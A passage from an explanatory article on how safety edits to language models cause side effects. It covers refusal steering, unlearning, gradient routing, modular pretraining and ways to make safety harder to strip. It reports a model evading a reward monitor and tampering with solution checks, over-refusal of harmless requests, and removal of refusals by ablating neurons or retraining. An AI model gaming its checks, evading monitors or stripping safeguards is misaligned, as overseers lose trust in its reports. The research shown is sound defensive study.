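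Side effects also depend on the amount of training. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. Yet ten examples were enough to raise the share of safe answers from 38 to 89 percent. Most of the benefit seems to come early and much of the damage later, as in the steering experiment. But after training on just those ten examples, the model refused 48 percent of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, up from none before.

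### Why steering lowers test scores

When O'Brien and colleagues strengthened Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature, the model did worse on school math. The drop didn't come from refusals, since the researchers found none in any of the general tests. The steered model gave more wrong answers, and on multiple-choice questions it strongly favored option C.

They then steered a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, and the damage to general abilities was sometimes even greater. In one answer the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses thus probably come from this way of steering, and they aren't good evidence that refusal and arithmetic share any parts. In a similar experiment, steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60 to 80 percent and lowered the general knowledge score from 68 to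 59 percent.

Superposition offers a possible explanation. The theory section showed that deleting a feature's direction **u** takes away only the square of the cosine from another feature **v**. Steering instead *adds* a multiple s of **u**, so later layers that look for **v** find

**v** · (**v** + s**u**) = 1 + s × cosine

If **u** and **v** have a cosine of 0.1, deleting **u** removes 1 percent of **v**'s signal. Adding **u** at a strength of 10 doubles the reading for **v**, and produces a false reading of 1 when **v** is absent. Adding a direction at high strength therefore disturbs every overlapping feature far more than deleting it would. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and say the mechanism remains unclear.

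They suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as risky. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary questions, the average loss in general knowledge at strength 12 would fall from 33 points to less than 2. Like the edit to the *BCL11A* enhancer, this confines a damaging change to the places that need it. The system would still not steer on unsafe requests that the classifier missed.

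Side effects may also depend on when the edit is made. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues studied "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activity for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. Subtracting one of these directions after fine-tuning reduced the trait, but large subtractions also lowered general-knowledge scores. Adding the direction during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards limited how much of the trait the model acquired, and lowered general-knowledge scores less. This is probably because the added direction already supplied the trait, so fine-tuning changed the weights less to produce it.

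### Removing memorized text

Language models can recite long passages from their training text, which raises privacy and copyright problems. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this ability from OLMo 2, a model with seven billion weights, using the curvature of the loss rather than a list of passages to forget.

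Changing the weights behind a memorized passage ruins the model's recall of it, so the loss on that passage curves sharply. But each passage is sensitive to a different direction in the weights, so these directions look flat when curvature is averaged over many passages. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, each with a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the others'. The average curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that supports grammar might have a curvature of just 5 for each passage, but its average is also 5 because every passage depends on it.

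The researchers split the weight matrices of the multi-layer perceptrons into simple pieces and deleted those with the lowest average curvature. To test recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with the next 48. On a list of passages to forget, the edit worked as well as an earlier method trained on that list. Compared with that method, it also removed far more of the memorized passages that were not on the list and left the model better at predicting ordinary text.

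But the model got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. It could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the answer, and its logical reasoning survived and sometimes improved. Performance fell more on tasks that had relied more on the deleted pieces. Merullo and colleagues infer that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialized directions that little else uses. A direction can be flat on average because it matters for few texts, but it may be essential for those.

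### Telling the causes apart

All these side effects would look alike in a table of test scores, so researchers need to run further tests on the edited model to find the cause. Suppose an edit lowers a model's score on medical questions from 80 to 50 percent. The researchers first keep the edited model from refusing, and the score rises to 70, so refusals mediated 20 of the 30 lost points. They then notice that most of the toxic examples they used to choose the weights were about illness. They choose the weights again with more varied examples, still keep the model from refusing, and get a score of 77, so another 7 points were spurious. The last 3 may be direct or may have an untested cause. These shares are approximate because the effects may not simply add up.

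Most of the studies stop before this stage, so some of the causes in this table are only the likeliest ones:

| Side effect | Likely cause | Test | Remedy if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxified models handle a dialect badly | Spurious: labels confuse dialect with toxicity | Repeat with raters who know the dialect | Better labels |
| Short refusals harm reasoning | Mediated: the model learns to think briefly or to refuse | Make it reason at length without refusing | More varied examples, or fewer |
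| Steering toward refusal harms math | Spurious: a strong push disturbs other features | Steer an unrelated feature equally hard | Weaker or conditional steering |
| Removing recitation harms arithmetic | Direct or spurious | Restore the deleted pieces a few at a time | Depends on the result |

Of these tests, only the one for steering resembles an experiment researchers have run, in which O'Brien and colleagues steered the philosophy feature. The evidence on short refusals is suggestive. Xie and colleagues report that their safety-trained models repeated stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they think this repetition explains why the models' solutions to math problems differed so much from the original model's. If so, the models may still have some of the reasoning ability they seem to have lost. Another way to test this explanation would be to train the model on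 harmless questions with equally short, uniform answers. If reasoning suffers just as much, the safety content of the training did not cause the loss.

The arithmetic case is the least settled because Merullo and colleagues deleted a great many pieces at once. If restoring some of them brings back arithmetic but not recitation, the pleiotropy was spurious, and a finer edit would avoid the damage. If the two abilities always return together, even when researchers restore the smallest pieces they can separate, the same pieces are probably used for both. A developer would then have to keep both abilities or lose both, unless the model could use a calculator for arithmetic.

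## Training methods that confine a behavior to chosen weights

In pruning and most other safety edits, developers start with a finished network and look for the weights behind a behavior. They can instead decide before training where the behavior will go. They reserve some weights, arrange the training so that text teaching the behavior changes mainly those weights, and delete the reserved weights afterwards. Separability seems to have been a by-product of ordinary alignment training in the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned. Developers who reserve weights aim for it deliberately, but they have to label training text and, in most versions, train the model from the beginning.

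### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which text can change which weights. Their method adds a number m, called a mask, to the usual training step. In the simplest form, a weight w becomes

w − η × m × (∂L/∂w)

The mask m depends on both the text and the weight. If m is 1, the text changes the weight as usual, and if m is 0, the weight stays the same. The masks affect only the updates, so the whole network still takes part in predicting the text, and the reserved weights can use features that other weights compute.

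In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the stories. They first added extra neurons to some layers. When the model trained on selected words in the forest stories, they reduced or reversed the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so most of the learning took place in the extra neurons. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

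The alternative is to filter out the forest stories and train a new model on the rest. When every forest story was labeled, filtering made the ability to predict them hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of this ability than filtering did. But routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the more text was routed, the worse it became.

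Cloud and colleagues attribute the tolerance for missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Suppose the labeled stories have trained the extra neurons to give "tree" a probability of 0.9 after "the squirrel climbed the". In training, the upward push on the correct word's score is proportional to 1 minus the word's probability, so an unlabeled story with the same phrase produces a push of only 0.1. Without the extra neurons, the probability might be 0.1 and the push 0.9, and the original neurons would soon learn to predict "tree" themselves.

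Absorption can also extend to related subjects. In a model with 303 million weights, the researchers confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, across 13 layers. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, and increasing it made the model write about California. This spread helps a developer remove a whole subject using a few labels, but it is a side effect when the developer wants to remove only California.

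In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The model had evidently come to use them for ordinary text as well, presumably because ordinary words could change them too. Some retraining on web text, followed by a little on two of the biology texts, reduced the increase to 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text. The remaining difference suggests that the method did remove some knowledge of hazardous biology, but the difference is small.

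### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce this damage. They divide the training text into three groups:

| Text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the subject to remove | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as something else | Set to zero | All other weights |
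| Unlabeled | Active | All weights |

Shilov and colleagues train the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so deleting those weights later damages the network less. Their masks also cancel the changes to the weights themselves. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the gradient at the outputs of neurons, which still let the routed text change those neurons' output weights.

They first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons. To study imperfect labels, they left part of the Spanish unlabeled and measured how much of it the model learned outside the reserved weights:

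leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabeled Spanish tokens

In one case, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, about 0.007. In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even with 40 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, and it was higher in smaller models. With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from every token the filter misses. The unlabeled Spanish mostly updated the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. The model's English got somewhat worse. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, it was about as good as the English of a filtered model that had completed 80 percent of its training.

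The second test was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled whole articles, so an article labeled as medicine might also teach some biology. Masking removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. On those three neighboring subjects, the masked model did better than the model filtered for all four subjects and worse than the one filtered only for biology. On general subjects, masking hurt performance about as much as losing 5 percent of the training would.

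The masked model needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to reach the level of an ordinary model, as many as the heavily filtered model needed. A model that had biology removed by a standard method after training needed only 50. The masked model's slightly poorer general abilities may account for some of its resistance. The later stages of its relearning looked much like those of a lightly filtered model that was equally good at other subjects. Even so, relearning a confined subject seems to take about as long as learning it for the first time, which is about the best one can expect from any removal method.

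### A module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable parts. The model has a large shared core and one small module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could turn on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. This gives the network something like the switch that made the *BCL11A* edit possible, except that the developers build it in instead of having to find it.

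The researchers measured results with a compute ratio, where 0.6 means that a model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. In models with 800 million weights, when half of the training text was unlabeled, the ratio averaged 0.60 for subjects whose modules were off, compared with 0.85 for filtering. With complete labels, the modular model came close to matching five separately filtered models, using about a fifth of the training compute. This held from 50 million to five billion weights, although the researchers trained the largest models only once.

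A simpler approach is to train the core without the four subjects, freeze it, and then train a small LoRA add-on for each subject. This did equally well when the labels were complete, but the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active, whereas the modules did not.

### Confining a behavior

Behaviors are harder to label than subjects, particularly if the model can learn to hide them. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. In one of their small examples, a model earns 1 point for naming the color of a banana and, because of a deliberate flaw in the scoring, another 0.1 for each "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A monitoring program catches the first three words but misses "indeed". When the researchers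 subtracted points for the words the monitor caught, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently.

Their alternative doesn't change the score and uses the monitor only to choose which weights to update. They add two sets of new neurons to a finished model. Training on an answer that the monitor flags changes only the first set, and training on any other answer changes both. At the end of this training, they delete the first set. The model gains nothing by evading the monitor, since being flagged doesn't lower an answer's score.

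The researchers tested this on a model with eight billion weights that had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return the program that checked its solutions. It could therefore cheat by changing the checks, and the monitor recognized only the crudest way of doing so. With a penalty, the model gave up that method and cheated in another way on about 26 percent of puzzles. With routing, it cheated on up to 38 percent before the deletion and almost never afterwards. On puzzles where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. The reduction in cheating depended on the routing, because the model still cheated on about 22 percent of puzzles when the researchers let every answer change both sets of neurons and then deleted one.

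The method may have succeeded for a reason specific to learning by trial and error. The model was already getting high scores by cheating in the way the monitor recognized, so it had little to gain from discovering other ways and produced hardly any unrecognized cheating to learn from. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of absorption. They also describe two ways the method can fail. Useful skills can end up in the neurons that the developers delete, and cheating can survive if what the first set learns doesn't carry over to the kinds of cheating the monitor misses.

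### What the reserved weights are for

The case for saying that weights are *for* something is strongest for reserved weights. A weight's selected function depends on its training history, which researchers can only reconstruct for ordinary weights. Shilov and colleagues arranged that history for the reserved weights, so that text labeled as Spanish could change hardly any other weights and text labeled as English couldn't change the reserved weights at all.

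The reserved weights probably still acquired some other uses. Three-quarters of the English text had no label and could change every weight, as could 90 percent of the Wikipedia text on subjects other than biology.

Developers reserve weights so that they can delete them, but training shapes those weights to predict the labeled text. Routing controls only where the model learns from that text, so what the weights learn still depends on the labels. If the examples labeled toxic are mostly slang, the reserved weights would mostly learn to predict slang, just as a search of a finished model using those examples would mostly find weights for slang.

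### Why confinement leaks

A skill can't be confined to the reserved weights if other text also teaches it. Roland and colleagues illustrate this with children's stories. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did after 65 percent of its training. For the modular model with its deadline module off, the figure was 61 percent. Predicting these stories mostly requires plain English, which the model needs for every other story, so the figure could reach zero only if the model forgot English.

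Blocking every update to the shared weights makes the model learn the confined subject less well. In the 800-million-weight model, Roland and colleagues let text on the four subjects change the shared weights half of the time. Allowing these changes more often makes the model better at a subject when its module is on, but the model also retains more knowledge of the subject when the module is off.

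The same trade-off would apply to harmful behavior. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. They hope that routing can isolate a smaller dangerous part, but accept that removing an ability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it. Reserved weights could hold the slurs and stock phrases of threatening letters, but not the knowledge of what frightens people, because the model also needs that to write crime novels. A model that has lost a body of knowledge can also still use it when the prompt supplies it.

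### Localized architectures

Another approach is to design networks whose parts interact less in the first place. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that such networks would be easier to understand and control. One of their models for this is an older statistical method that adds up a separate function of each input:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

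f₁ shows what x₁ contributes, and deleting it leaves the contribution of x₂ unchanged. The method does badly when inputs matter in combination, as they do in language. Suppose x₁ records whether a sentence contains "idiot" and x₂ records whether it addresses the reader. An insult usually requires both, so the formula needs an extra term, g(x₁, x₂), that depends on both inputs together. Adding more such terms makes the contributions harder to separate.

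Seet and colleagues attribute some of the entanglement to today's hardware. Graphics processors exchange data so quickly that densely connected networks are practical to train. Slower communication would favor networks with fewer connections and more capable units, as in the brain, where doctors can treat some disorders by stimulating one small region. The closest example in software is a training method that penalizes connections between distant neurons, which made small networks more modular with little loss of performance.

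This argument is mostly by analogy, and the hardware that seems most suitable is still speculative. A local part can also be highly pleiotropic. If all of a network's grammar sat in one place, deleting it would ruin everything the model writes. Localization makes a part easier to find, whereas gradient routing also gives developers some influence over what the part does.

### Making safety costly to remove

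Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can edit them and may want to remove the model's refusals. Some researchers therefore try to make safety *less* separable from the rest of the model.

Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that refusal should rest on several independent pathways, so that a model still refuses if one fails. They take the principle from engineering, where a fail-closed lock stays locked when the power goes out. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) similarly train models to spread refusal over more neurons.

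Coalson and Hong's training had little effect on usefulness, with average accuracy across five models on six general tests going from 63.4 to 62.9 percent. They then removed neurons that refusals depended on. In three of the four original models they tested, disabling most refusals this way reduced accuracy by less than 8 percent. After the new training, it reduced accuracy by about 19 percent. One explanation is that refusals had come to depend on neurons that useful answers also depend on. Another is that once refusals are spread more widely, disabling them requires removing more neurons, which tends to damage a model even if none of those neurons is especially important for useful answers.

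Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, create the dependence directly. They train a model so that the gradients for harmful and useful examples point in opposing directions. Let **a** be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and **b** the gradient of the loss on useful ones. Someone who retrains the model on harmful examples moves its weights by −η**a**, and for a small step this changes the loss on useful examples by about

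−η (**a**·**b**)

If both gradients have length 1, their cosine is −0.5 and η is 0.1, each step toward harmful answers raises the loss on useful examples by 0.05, making the model less useful. In a Llama model with seven billion weights, the preparation alone lowered average accuracy on four general tests from 51.6 to 50.8 percent. After intensive retraining on harmful examples, accuracy fell below 30 percent, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked about as well, reaching 89.7 percent accuracy at sorting news articles by topic, compared with 90.0 percent without the preparation.

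### When to separate and when to share

The better strategy depends on who is likely to edit the model and what they want to remove. If developers want to remove a harmful ability before release, it helps to confine that ability to its own weights. If somebody else may try to remove a safeguard after release, having it share weights with other behaviors makes it harder to remove. Developers can use both strategies in one model, because refusing dangerous requests and being able to carry them out are different traits. For example, a developer could delete a virology module and also spread refusals across the rest of the network.

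Both approaches have drawbacks. A module that holds dangerous knowledge is convenient for anyone who obtains it, and Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back on fully restored what it held. Developers who release a model's weights would therefore have to delete the module, not just turn it off. Shared safeguards are harder to correct. If a model refuses harmless questions about investments for several independent reasons, fixing one may not stop the refusals. A self-destructive model might also break down when a moderator retrains it on abusive messages for a legitimate purpose.

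Some harmful abilities are also useful for safety. Deleting a module for hostile text would probably make a model worse at moderation, just as filtering such text out of the training data did. Developers could keep the module in a moderation tool that only labels messages and delete it from a chatbot that writes messages.
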